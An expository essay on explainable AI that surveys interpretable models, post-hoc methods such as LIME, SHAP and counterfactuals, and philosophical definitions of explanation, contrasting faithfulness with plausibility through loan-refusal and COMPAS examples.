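# Explainable AI: what counts as an explanation, and whether it can be both faithful and comprehensible

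## Black-box models and the ways of explaining them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. Given an input, such as the details on a loan application, it returns an output, such as the probability that the borrower will default. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn an input into an output. XAI researchers either build models that people can understand directly or produce separate explanations of black-box models. Their recurring difficulty is that an accurate explanation may be too complex to follow, and simplifying it may make it misdescribe the model.

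Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 60% chance of default and the bank refuses the loan. Several people may ask why, and each wants a different answer, as Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) describe in *AI Explainability 360*, an account of an IBM software toolkit. The applicant wants the reasons for the refusal and some idea of how to reverse it. The regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law. The bank's engineer wants to know where the model is unsure of its outputs, in order to improve it. An explanation of a single output is called local, and an explanation of the model's general behaviour is called global. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial supervisors, associate local explanations with customers and global ones with developers and regulators.

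### Secrecy and complexity

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a set of interviews with banks and their supervisors, describes a bank that deliberately kept its own staff from seeing in detail how their lending system worked, so that they could not game it. Sometimes the bank itself does not fully understand the AI it uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

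Disclosing how a model works ends its secrecy but does little to make a complex model understandable. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on data from a competition run that year by FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score. The data cover 23 features of applicants for home-equity credit, such as the number of recent credit inquiries. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 17 and 5 units and roughly 500 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in large language models. A bank could print all 500 on one sheet of paper, but a rejected applicant would still not know the reason, because every feature feeds into every unit of the first layer and mixes there with all the others.

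### Models that people can read

One option is to replace the black box with an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that researchers recognise only a few types of model as interpretable: decision trees, rules and linear models.

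*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of this kind, built for the FICO competition. It sorts the 23 features into 10 subscales, each of which works like a points table. One table covers the "external risk estimate", which summarises other risk markers and is better when higher. An applicant at 63 or below receives 1.799 points towards default, one between 64 and 70 receives 1.017, and one above 80 loses 1.094. The subscale turns its points into a probability (81.9% for somebody in the lowest band), and the model combines the ten probabilities into a final one. Our applicant could trace the whole calculation, and the regulator could read the same tables to confirm that a better risk estimate never counts against anyone. The model was as accurate on these data as ordinary neural networks.

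Arya and colleagues describe an even smaller rival entry, a winning submission that consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), which develops the points-table model further, argues that such a coarse model is unlikely to rank applicants well by risk, and lenders often need the ranking as well as the yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that claims of inherent interpretability need to be verified. For example, researchers had treated attention, the weights that a language network places on each word, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

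### Copying the whole model

A bank can explain its black-box model without replacing it by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. A global surrogate is meant to match the original for every possible applicant. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) worked with 1,328 mortgages that the bank BBVA had granted in Mexico. They trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They then generated a million artificial applicants at random, recorded the model's output for each, and trained a single decision tree on those outputs. A refused applicant could follow one path down this tree, such as "income below this, debts above that, refuse".

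The boosted model classified 79% of the real test loans correctly and the copy about 74%. These figures measure accuracy against what borrowers did, not fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues define as how well the surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs, right or wrong. Even the accuracies are unimpressive, since 77% of the borrowers repaid and approving everyone would have beaten the copy. Unceta and colleagues also put no limit on the size of the tree, and a tree grown on a million points can easily have too many branches for anyone to read.

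Agreement on outputs also does not show how the black box reaches them. Rudin notes that a surrogate can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. For instance, a surrogate of our bank's model might sort people by postcode even though the model uses only income, which varies with postcode.

### LIME: a simple model near one applicant

A surrogate can be much simpler if it has to be right only about applicants similar to this one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is based on this idea. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the supplier keeps the model's workings secret.

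LIME first rewrites the input as a row of ones and zeros that a person can read. For a loan application, a one might mean "income below £35,000" or "missed a payment last year".

1. It perturbs the input, making some thousands of variants of the applicant by switching a random selection of the ones to zeros. One variant has no missed payment, another has a higher income and fewer cards.
2. It turns each variant back into a full application, submits it to the bank's model and records the probability of default.
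3. It weights each variant by closeness. A variant that differs from the real applicant in one respect counts for a lot, and one that differs in most respects counts for almost nothing.
4. It fits a sparse linear model to the weighted variants, that is, a weighted sum in which only a few features have any weight at all.

The result might be that the missed payment added 22 points to the probability of default and the low income 15. In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) for applicant x is

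ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the bank's model, G is the family of candidate explanations (here, linear models), g is one of them, and πₓ measures closeness to x. The loss L penalizes differences between g and f. For every variant z, whose row of ones and zeros is z′, LIME multiplies the squared gap between the two outputs, (f(z) − g(z′))², by the closeness πₓ(z), then adds up the results. Ribeiro and colleagues make the complexity penalty Ω(g) a hard limit by setting it to zero if g uses at most K features and infinity otherwise. Searching every combination of K features would take too long, so they pick the features with lasso, a form of regression that drives weak weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

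People have to choose K and how quickly closeness falls off with distance, neither of which comes from the model under study. If f bends sharply even near the applicant, no short weighted sum will fit, though the size of L on the variants gives some warning of this.

Engineers may gain the most from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME's explanation gave much of the weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure alone would have given an engineer no reason to look further.

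### Dividing the score among the features

LIME's weights are one example of feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which calculates these numbers differently. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

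A model with only two features, income and debts, might give the average applicant a 20% chance of default and a particular applicant 60%. The 40-point difference has to be divided between the two features. Revealing the applicant's income first raises the output from 20% to 30%, and revealing the debts next raises it to 60%, so income accounts for 10 points and debts for 30. Revealing the debts first raises the output from 20% to 35%, and revealing income then raises it to 60%, so income accounts for 25 points and debts for 15. The order matters because the model treats low income and heavy debts together as worse than the sum of the two. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which gives 17.5 points for income and 22.5 for debts, adding up to 40. With 23 features there are over eight million subsets to consider, so in practice software estimates the values from samples.

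Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this division meets three conditions. The shares must sum to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes in a way that gives that feature a larger effect. They also showed that LIME's formula gives the same values when the variants are weighted in a particular way and the complexity penalty Ω is zero. Without that penalty, basic SHAP does not limit the number of features in an explanation, so our applicant would get 23 numbers. Common shortcuts for computing SHAP values assume that features vary independently, but income and debts do not. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the known limits of post-hoc methods, including LIME and SHAP.

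The usual attribution for images is a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a network's score with respect to each pixel and drew pixels with large derivatives as bright. This too is a linear approximation around one input, but its weights are the derivatives, so the method needs access to the inside of the model. The equivalent for a loan would be 23 shades, one per feature.

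A derivative measures how far the score would move if an entry changed slightly, which can differ greatly from what the entry contributed. In Chen and colleagues' points table, an applicant with an external risk estimate of 50 gets the heaviest penalty, but the derivative there is zero because 49 and 51 get the same number of points. Integrated Gradients, a later method, avoids this problem by adding up derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one. For photographs, the standard reference is a black image. Modarres and colleagues found no obvious equivalent for loans, and in their tests, changing the reference could alter an applicant's explanation as much as the applicant's own profile did.

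### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, without describing how the model works. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a loan applicant learns that they were refused because their income was £30,000 and that they would have been accepted with an income of £45,000. The general form is that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else constant. Ideally, the change is the smallest that would produce p′, which Wachter et al. describe using a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world".

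However, closeness has to be measured, and it is not obvious whether £15,000 more income is a smaller change than closing two credit cards. Some small changes are also impossible, such as becoming younger. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single closest one. They want these to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it and get a different one next time. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* argues that, for the last of these uses, the lender would have to find out how difficult each change would be for the particular applicant, which may be harder than predicting the default.

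This is probably the post-hoc form best suited to the applicant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, argues that the output of current explanation tools is meant for developers and alien to people without machine learning experience. The income example requires no such experience. But it compares only two points, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it about how the bank treats other applicants.

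### When an explanation is faithful, and when it only convinces

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process by which the model reaches its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Comprehensibility, a third quality, is how well the intended recipient can follow and use the explanation. Researchers mostly approximate it by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, although Guidotti and colleagues observe that it also depends on the recipient's expertise and available time.

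A refusal letter that cites "too many accounts open" is easy to follow and sounds right, but Chen and colleagues point out that the same model may have approved somebody else with just as many accounts. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when people act on it. They also doubt that asking people can reveal that an explanation is unfaithful. If a tool highlighted random meaningful words whenever a model was right and random punctuation whenever it was wrong, users would get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, but these make different assumptions, and their results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness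 as an open problem.

The two terms of LIME's formula show why faithfulness and comprehensibility can conflict. If the bank's model depends on only two features near our applicant, a sum of two terms will keep both L and Ω low, and there is no conflict. If it depends on how twenty features combine, any explanation short enough for a letter will be wrong about some of the applicant's near neighbours, and one that is right about all of them may be as hard to read as the model. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. The formula does not determine how much error to accept for a shorter explanation, so whoever sets K has to decide.

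## Competing definitions of explanation and explainability

The amount of error acceptable in a short explanation depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have debated this since the 1940s, usually in relation to natural events. They disagree about what connects an explanation to the thing explained, but the main accounts all require the explanation to be true. Several well-known definitions in AI do not, and under some, a reason the bank made up would arguably count as an explanation.

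### Deriving the outcome from laws

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, explained this by combining particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is now in hot water) with general laws (glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury more than glass, and glass conducts heat slowly). Together these entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise. On their account, a scientific explanation is an argument of this kind. It has to meet four conditions:

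1. The description of the event follows logically from the explaining sentences.
2. Those sentences include at least one general law that the argument needs.
3. Observation or experiment could test them.
4. They are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring an explanation to be strongly supported by the available evidence instead of true. They rejected this because an explanation would then be correct until somebody found contrary evidence and incorrect afterwards, whereas people ordinarily say it was wrong all along.

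For a loan refusal, the law would be a rule about the model, such as "it predicts at least a 50% chance of default for every applicant with an income below £35,000 and a missed payment in the past year". The particular facts would come from the application. A path down a decision tree explains an output in this way.

An argument can meet all four conditions and explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two standard examples. In the first, one can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also derive the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. In the second, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so John Jones, who takes them, will not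 become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. A surrogate model can fail in the same way, as does the rule that sorts applicants by postcode when the bank's model uses only income.

### Citing causes

The obvious repair is to require that explanations cite causes. The philosopher Wesley Salmon first tried to define causal relevance in terms of probabilities, but different causal arrangements can produce the same correlations, and he later abandoned the attempt. His 1984 account explains an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A genuine process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. A shadow doesn't qualify, because a change to its shape disappears once the interference stops. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts Hempel's theory, which deals only with logical form, with Salmon's, which requires real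 processes.

In a bank's neural network, such a trace would follow the applicant's 23 numbers through every unit to the output. It would be true, and a computer could print it, but it would include everything that took part in the calculation without identifying what mattered to the refusal.

James Woodward's theory (2003) is more selective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it connects explanation with information useful for manipulation and control. On this view, the missed payment helps to explain the refusal if removing it would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals give this sort of information directly, and LIME approximates it by switching features off. However, one could manipulate either the form or the applicant's actual finances. Changing the income entry on the form affects that entry alone, while a real rise in income may also reduce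 the applicant's debts and so change several entries.

### Answering somebody's question

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that these accounts go wrong by treating explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. He held that an explanation answers a why-question, and that context determines the question. The question has three parts: the thing that happened (Pₖ), a set of alternatives including it (the contrast class X), and the kind of reason wanted (the relevance relation R). An answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A".

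"Why did the bank refuse me?" is therefore several questions. If the applicant is comparing themselves with a neighbour whom the bank approved, the answer may be the missed payment. If they are comparing this application with their own successful one last year, when the missed payment was already on file, the answer may be a new debt. R can also vary, since the applicant may want to know what caused the output, while the regulator may want to know what purpose the rule serves.

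A satisfying answer can still be a bad one. Van Fraassen's rules require that Pₖ and A be true, that the other members of X be false, and that A favour Pₖ over them by raising its probability. A must also be better than rival answers. It is a poor answer if another factor screens it off, meaning that A makes no difference to the probability once that factor is known. The postcode rule fails this test, because once a person's income is known, their postcode makes no difference to the probability of the model's output.

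Hempel and Salmon accepted that understanding depends on the audience. A physicist may learn a lot from an explanation of the bending of starlight that uses the equations of general relativity, while a layperson may learn nothing. But Hempel and Salmon denied that this affects whether the explanation is correct. Their distinction between a correct explanation and one that an audience finds illuminating is close to the distinction between faithfulness and comprehensibility.

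The computer scientist Tim Miller started instead from how people explain things to each other. His 2019 review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, has had a large influence on XAI. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) summarises his main findings. Everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They are also selective, in that people cite a few causes out of many, and the selection is biased. They are social, since one person offers them to another. Causes also persuade people more than probabilities do, so a loan applicant would probably prefer "you missed a payment" to "60% of similar borrowers default".

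Lien and Cheng (2000), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that people choose the description of a cause that maximises the difference it makes to the probability of the effect, Pr(E | C) − Pr(E | not C). Suppose the bank refuses 50% of applicants who have ever missed a payment and 20% of those who have not, a difference of 30 points. If it refuses 80% of those who missed one in the past year and 25% of everyone else, the difference is 55 points, so we would expect people to prefer the second description. That description is also more informative, so an explanation can be both appealing and accurate.

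### Definitions used in AI

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 terms that AI researchers often use interchangeably, including "explainability", "interpretability" and "sensemaking". Their definitions differ in what is to be explained, whether they specify a recipient, and whether an explanation must be faithful to the model.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) concerns models more than explanations. Lipton calls a model transparent if a person can comprehend its mechanism, and he distinguishes three forms of transparency, which Sokol and Flach set out. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. It is algorithmically transparent if a person understands the procedure that produced it from the data. Chen and colleagues'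 points tables do well on the first two, since an applicant could work through all ten tables with a calculator. The 500-number network trained on the same data does badly on both, although its engineers can say exactly how they trained it. A huge decision tree falls in between, because every branch is readable but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. Sokol and Flach use trees of different sizes to argue that explainability requires the audience's understanding as well as transparency.

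Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly and "explainable" for black boxes with a post-hoc explanation attached. Such an explanation is a second model meant to reproduce the black box, and Rudin argues that it must sometimes be wrong. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) reject this sharp division in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*. They think every model is explainable to some degree, but that good explanations are easier to design for some models than for others.

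*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. It does not specify which human, and because it uses the word "explain", it does not settle what an explanation is. Guidotti and colleagues start from this definition and add that an explanation is an "interface" between people and a decision-maker that is both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision-maker. They also point out that definitions of this kind assume the understandable terms need no further explanation, which would not be true of "external risk estimate" for most applicants.

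In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Leilani Gilpin and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which means describing a system's internals in a way people can understand, from completeness, which means describing its operation accurately. A list of every parameter and operation in a neural network would be a perfectly complete explanation, but it would be useless to nearly everyone. They recommend judging an explanation method across the whole range from most interpretable to most complete. For LIME, this would mean examining explanations at many values of K, the number of features allowed.

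W. James Murdoch and colleagues (2019), as quoted by Rizzo and colleagues, describe an explanation as relevant knowledge extracted from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". These two kinds of relationship can differ. For example, borrowers who miss payments may default more often even if the bank's model ignores missed payments. That pattern would be knowledge about lending, but it would be a wrong explanation of the model's output.

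Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) define an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand. They do not mention accuracy in this definition. Because the definition depends on the audience, the same printout may count as an explanation for a bank's engineer but not for a loan applicant.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors that influence its results in a way that humans can understand. As written, this definition excludes factors that had no influence. An earlier ISO technical report on testing AI distinguishes interpretability, which is how well someone understands the underlying technology, from explainability, which is how well they understand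 how the system reached a given result.

### Two proposals from 2026

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger's *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) compares four earlier definitions from software engineering and combines three of them. The result defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand a matter, in a context and with a goal. They then tighten this definition by requiring that the information be "provably correct" and contribute "measurably" to the understanding. They believe this is achievable because software, unlike nature, corresponds to a model from the ground up, although they admit that models of its surroundings still involve idealization.

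This definition sets a very high standard and, taken literally, would disqualify much of what XAI researchers currently produce. One can prove that a list of a network's weights is correct, but the list will not measurably help an applicant. LIME's weights might help, but they only approximate the model and come with no proof of correctness. Leue and colleagues support the definition with two invented traffic scenarios. These illustrate why a driver would want correct information, but they don't show that a system can supply it.

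Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable. Zhong says that such definitions describe capacities and do not guarantee fidelity. In Zhong's view, a separate record should link each claim in an explanation to its source in the data, the model or an analysis, and state its assumptions and limitations.

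### Faithfulness without the audience

With so many meanings in use, researchers could test one quality and claim another. To prevent this, Jacovi and Goldberg separated faithfulness from plausibility. They note that what they call faithfulness has also been called fidelity, accountability, transparency, robustness and descriptive accuracy. Their example of plausibility alone is a text generator trained on explanations that people have written. It learns to produce similar text, but nothing in the training ties that text to what the model did. They imagine a judge who sees such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

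They doubt that people should be asked to judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. For a similar reason, they oppose scoring explanations against reasons that people have marked as correct. A model that refuses a good borrower may have done so for a bad reason, and a faithful explanation has to report that reason.

This leaves the problem of saying what a model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition, but they identified three assumptions behind the existing tests:

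- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical applicants with the same result should then get nearly the same explanation.
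- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. One can then erase the supposedly important parts and see whether the output changes.

None of the three assumptions is reliable. The postcode surrogate contradicts the first, and Rizzo and colleagues describe a classifier that could tell zebras from salmon either by their bodies or by the savannah and river behind them. Two classifiers could agree on every photograph tested even if one used the bodies and the other used the backgrounds. The third assumption fails whenever features interact, as income and debts did in the SHAP example. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse the assumptions, and they set them out partly so that others can dispute them.

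Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs. Researchers can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep doing so. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A bank might then find that its explanations are highly faithful for salaried applicants but much less so for the self-employed. The argument assumes that the explanation is simpler than the model, so it is weaker for models that are already simple.

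### Faithful explanations that people misread

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) concluded that faithfulness was not enough. They studied text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. Researchers had regarded the highlighted words, called the rationale, as faithful by construction because the predictor has no other input.

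However, the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the position of the highlights. For example, it could highlight words near the beginning of a film review when the review is positive and near the end when it is negative. The predictor would then need only the position of the highlights, but a person reading the highlighted words would assume that their meaning mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

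Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible in practice by training another classifier to predict the decision from the pattern of highlights alone, without the words. On film reviews with two possible labels, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier reached 69% for one of the systems they tested and 54% for another. Text length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also predicted the decision better when taken from the highlighted text than from the full text. They acknowledge that this does not establish that the predictors used these signals, but nothing in the design prevents the predictors from doing so.

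In another failure, called the dominant selector, the words do carry meaning but hide the real decision. In a lending version, the selector might decide based on a postcode and then pass on only "three recent credit inquiries", having learned that this phrase leads the predictor to refuse the loan. The predictor did use the credit inquiries, so the rationale is faithful in the accepted sense, but it would still badly mislead the applicant.

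Jacovi and Goldberg explain these failures with an idea from Miller. When people explain behaviour, they give a chain of causes and also read an intention into it, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They do the same with software. If a translation system keeps translating "doctor" as a male doctor, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Similarly, a highlighted passage suggests that the system summarised the text and then judged the summary. Jacovi and Goldberg say an explanation has "aligned faithfulness" when its causal chain is accurate and works the way people will assume it does.

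Their remedy is to change the order so that the model first makes its decision from the full text, the selector then picks words as evidence for that decision, and the predictor checks that those words support it. People can now read the highlights only as evidence, which is the correct reading. This seems an improvement, but it makes faithfulness harder to assess, because what people read into an explanation depends on the model, the task and the person. Researchers can no longer establish aligned faithfulness from the model alone.

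### An invented reason for a refusal

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because of a low income combined with a missed payment. A separate program with no access to the model writes the refusal letter and gives the reason that has drawn the fewest complaints, "too many accounts open". The applicant does have twelve accounts and finds this reason convincing, but closing them would not have changed the model's decision.

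Most of the philosophers would reject the letter's reason. To satisfy Hempel and Oppenheim, the letter would need a law such as "the model refuses everyone with twelve accounts", which is false if the bank has approved anyone with twelve accounts. If the law happened to hold because everyone with twelve accounts also had a low income and a missed payment, the reason would meet their conditions, as the birth control pills explanation does. Salmon and Woodward would exclude it even then, because the accounts did not cause the output. Van Fraassen's rules also count against it, since income and the missed payment screen off the number of accounts. Yet the reason has all the features that Miller found in everyday explanations. It presents one selected factor as the cause, is offered to a particular person, and suggests a contrast with applicants who have fewer accounts.

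The definitions from AI divide more evenly:

| Definition | What is explained | To whom | Must it be true to the model? | Does the invented reason count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton (transparency) | The model | A person examining it | Yes, the person sees the model itself | No |
| Rudin ("explainable") | A black box | Not fixed | It should reproduce the outputs | No, unless the reason predicts refusals |
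| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Not fixed | Any human | Not stated | Arguably yes |
| Guidotti and colleagues | The model or one output | Humans | Yes, as an accurate proxy | No, unless the reason predicts refusals |
| Gilpin and colleagues | The system's internals and operation | Humans | By degrees | Only as a very incomplete one |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Relationships in the data or model | Depends on the audience | It must be knowledge | No |
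| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The system's functioning | A stated audience | Not stated | Arguably yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system's results | Humans | The factors must have had influence | No |
| Sokol and Flach | A predictive system | A selected audience | It must draw on transparent insights | No |
| Rizzo and colleagues | One output or the model | Whoever asks why | It must use evidence from the model | No |
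| Leue and colleagues | A system or an aspect of it | A target group | Yes, provably | No |
| Zhong | An event or outcome | A specified audience | Not guaranteed | Yes, but with no source on record |

Defenders of the permissive definitions could reasonably reply that truth is implied, because misdescribing a system doesn't make its functioning clear. But a bank that wanted to call its letters explanations could read the same words differently. Rizzo and colleagues offer a more useful definition of an explanation as an interpretation of evidence from the model, given in answer to a why-question. By this definition, the invented reason is not an explanation, because it isn't based on any such evidence. If the program had looked at the model's internal weights and misunderstood them, its answer would be an unfaithful explanation.

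In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue that the kind of explanation needed depends on its purpose. They distinguish introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from post-hoc rationalisations, which an outside observer could have produced. When a service robot does something surprising, they think it may be better to give the user an acceptable reason than the true one, provided that it fits what the robot does. For compliance and accountability, they require the true reason. A loan refusal surely calls for the true reason too, but the applicant cannot tell which kind of explanation the letter contains.

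However, counting only faithful accounts as explanations creates two problems. Nobody can call an account an explanation until they have tested it against the model, and the tests rely on the disputed assumptions above. It is also awkward to call an explanation wrong, or 80% right. Treating faithfulness as a separate quality that comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, avoids both problems, provided that people who advertise an explainable system also report how faithful its explanations are.

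### How people in the field use the words

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems. Nine or ten came from industry (the paper gives both counts) and the rest from universities. Seven said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, "regardless of the model's inner workings" as one put it, and ten connected interpretability with the internals. This distinction is close to the one in the ISO report on testing and quite unlike Rudin's.

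Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people who called the words interchangeable also gave explainability the narrower meaning. Some of the confusion may therefore come from individuals using the terms inconsistently, as well as from disagreement between camps. The practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics. When asked what makes an explanation useful, the interviewees mentioned both reflecting what the model does and being easy to understand.

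Fifteen interviews can show that a disagreement exists and what forms it takes, but they provide little evidence of how common each view is. Even if the sample had been random, seven out of 15 would be compatible with anything from about a quarter to 70% of the whole field. Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 people through existing contacts, referrals and online searches; 14 expressed interest, and one more joined by referral. They warn against generalising from their percentages. The inconsistency itself is better supported. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on user studies, also found that researchers frequently use the terms interchangeably.

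## Whether a simplified, partly false account can explain

Most philosophers of explanation require an explanation to be true, and a short account of a complicated model is usually false about some inputs. By that standard, much of what XAI researchers produce may not explain anything. Rudin more or less accepts this and wants people to stop relying on such accounts when the stakes are high. Several philosophers reply that scientists routinely use models they know are false, and that some of these explain very well.

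### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model, built to reproduce the black box.
2. If the second model matched the black box on every input, people could use it in place of the black box.
3. If it does not match on every input, it is wrong about some of them.
4. Nobody can be sure whether a particular explanation is one of the wrong ones, so people cannot trust the explanations, or trust the black box because of them.
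5. For most high-stakes decisions, somebody could build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.

It follows that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

To illustrate the problem of trust, Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time. For a bank with 1,000 applicants, the two models would disagree on 100. The bank could find these 100 by running both models on every application, and could withhold the explanation from them. But comparing outputs would not identify applicants for whom the models give the same answer for different reasons, which seems the more serious problem.

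Rudin illustrates the problem with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict rearrest. In 2016, ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race still had an effect in their model after they controlled for age and criminal history, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If its scores vary nonlinearly with age, a linear model will miss part of the effect of age, and that part may show up as an effect of race because age and race are correlated. COMPAS may therefore not use race at all. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

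The argument is weaker against explanations of single outputs. An explanation that is exactly right about one applicant could not replace the bank's model, because it gives no output for anyone else. Rudin gives the example of a model that consists of hundreds of rules and refuses anyone who meets at least one of them. An applicant who meets the rule "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades" needs to see only that rule. It has just two conditions, it is true, and it would have led to a refusal whatever else was in the file. So even if a model takes several pages to write down, its decisions can still have short, true explanations. But this works because the model is made of rules, and a neural network contains no such rules to show the applicant.

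### Replacing the black box

Rudin recommends building an interpretable model in the first place. For example, an algorithm called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two models had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data.

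The short list is also easier to use correctly. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. A judge can also easily see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects many judges do not know this.

The comparison shows that COMPAS, a secret model, was no more accurate than a public one, but it does not show that a few rules can match a large neural network, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it.

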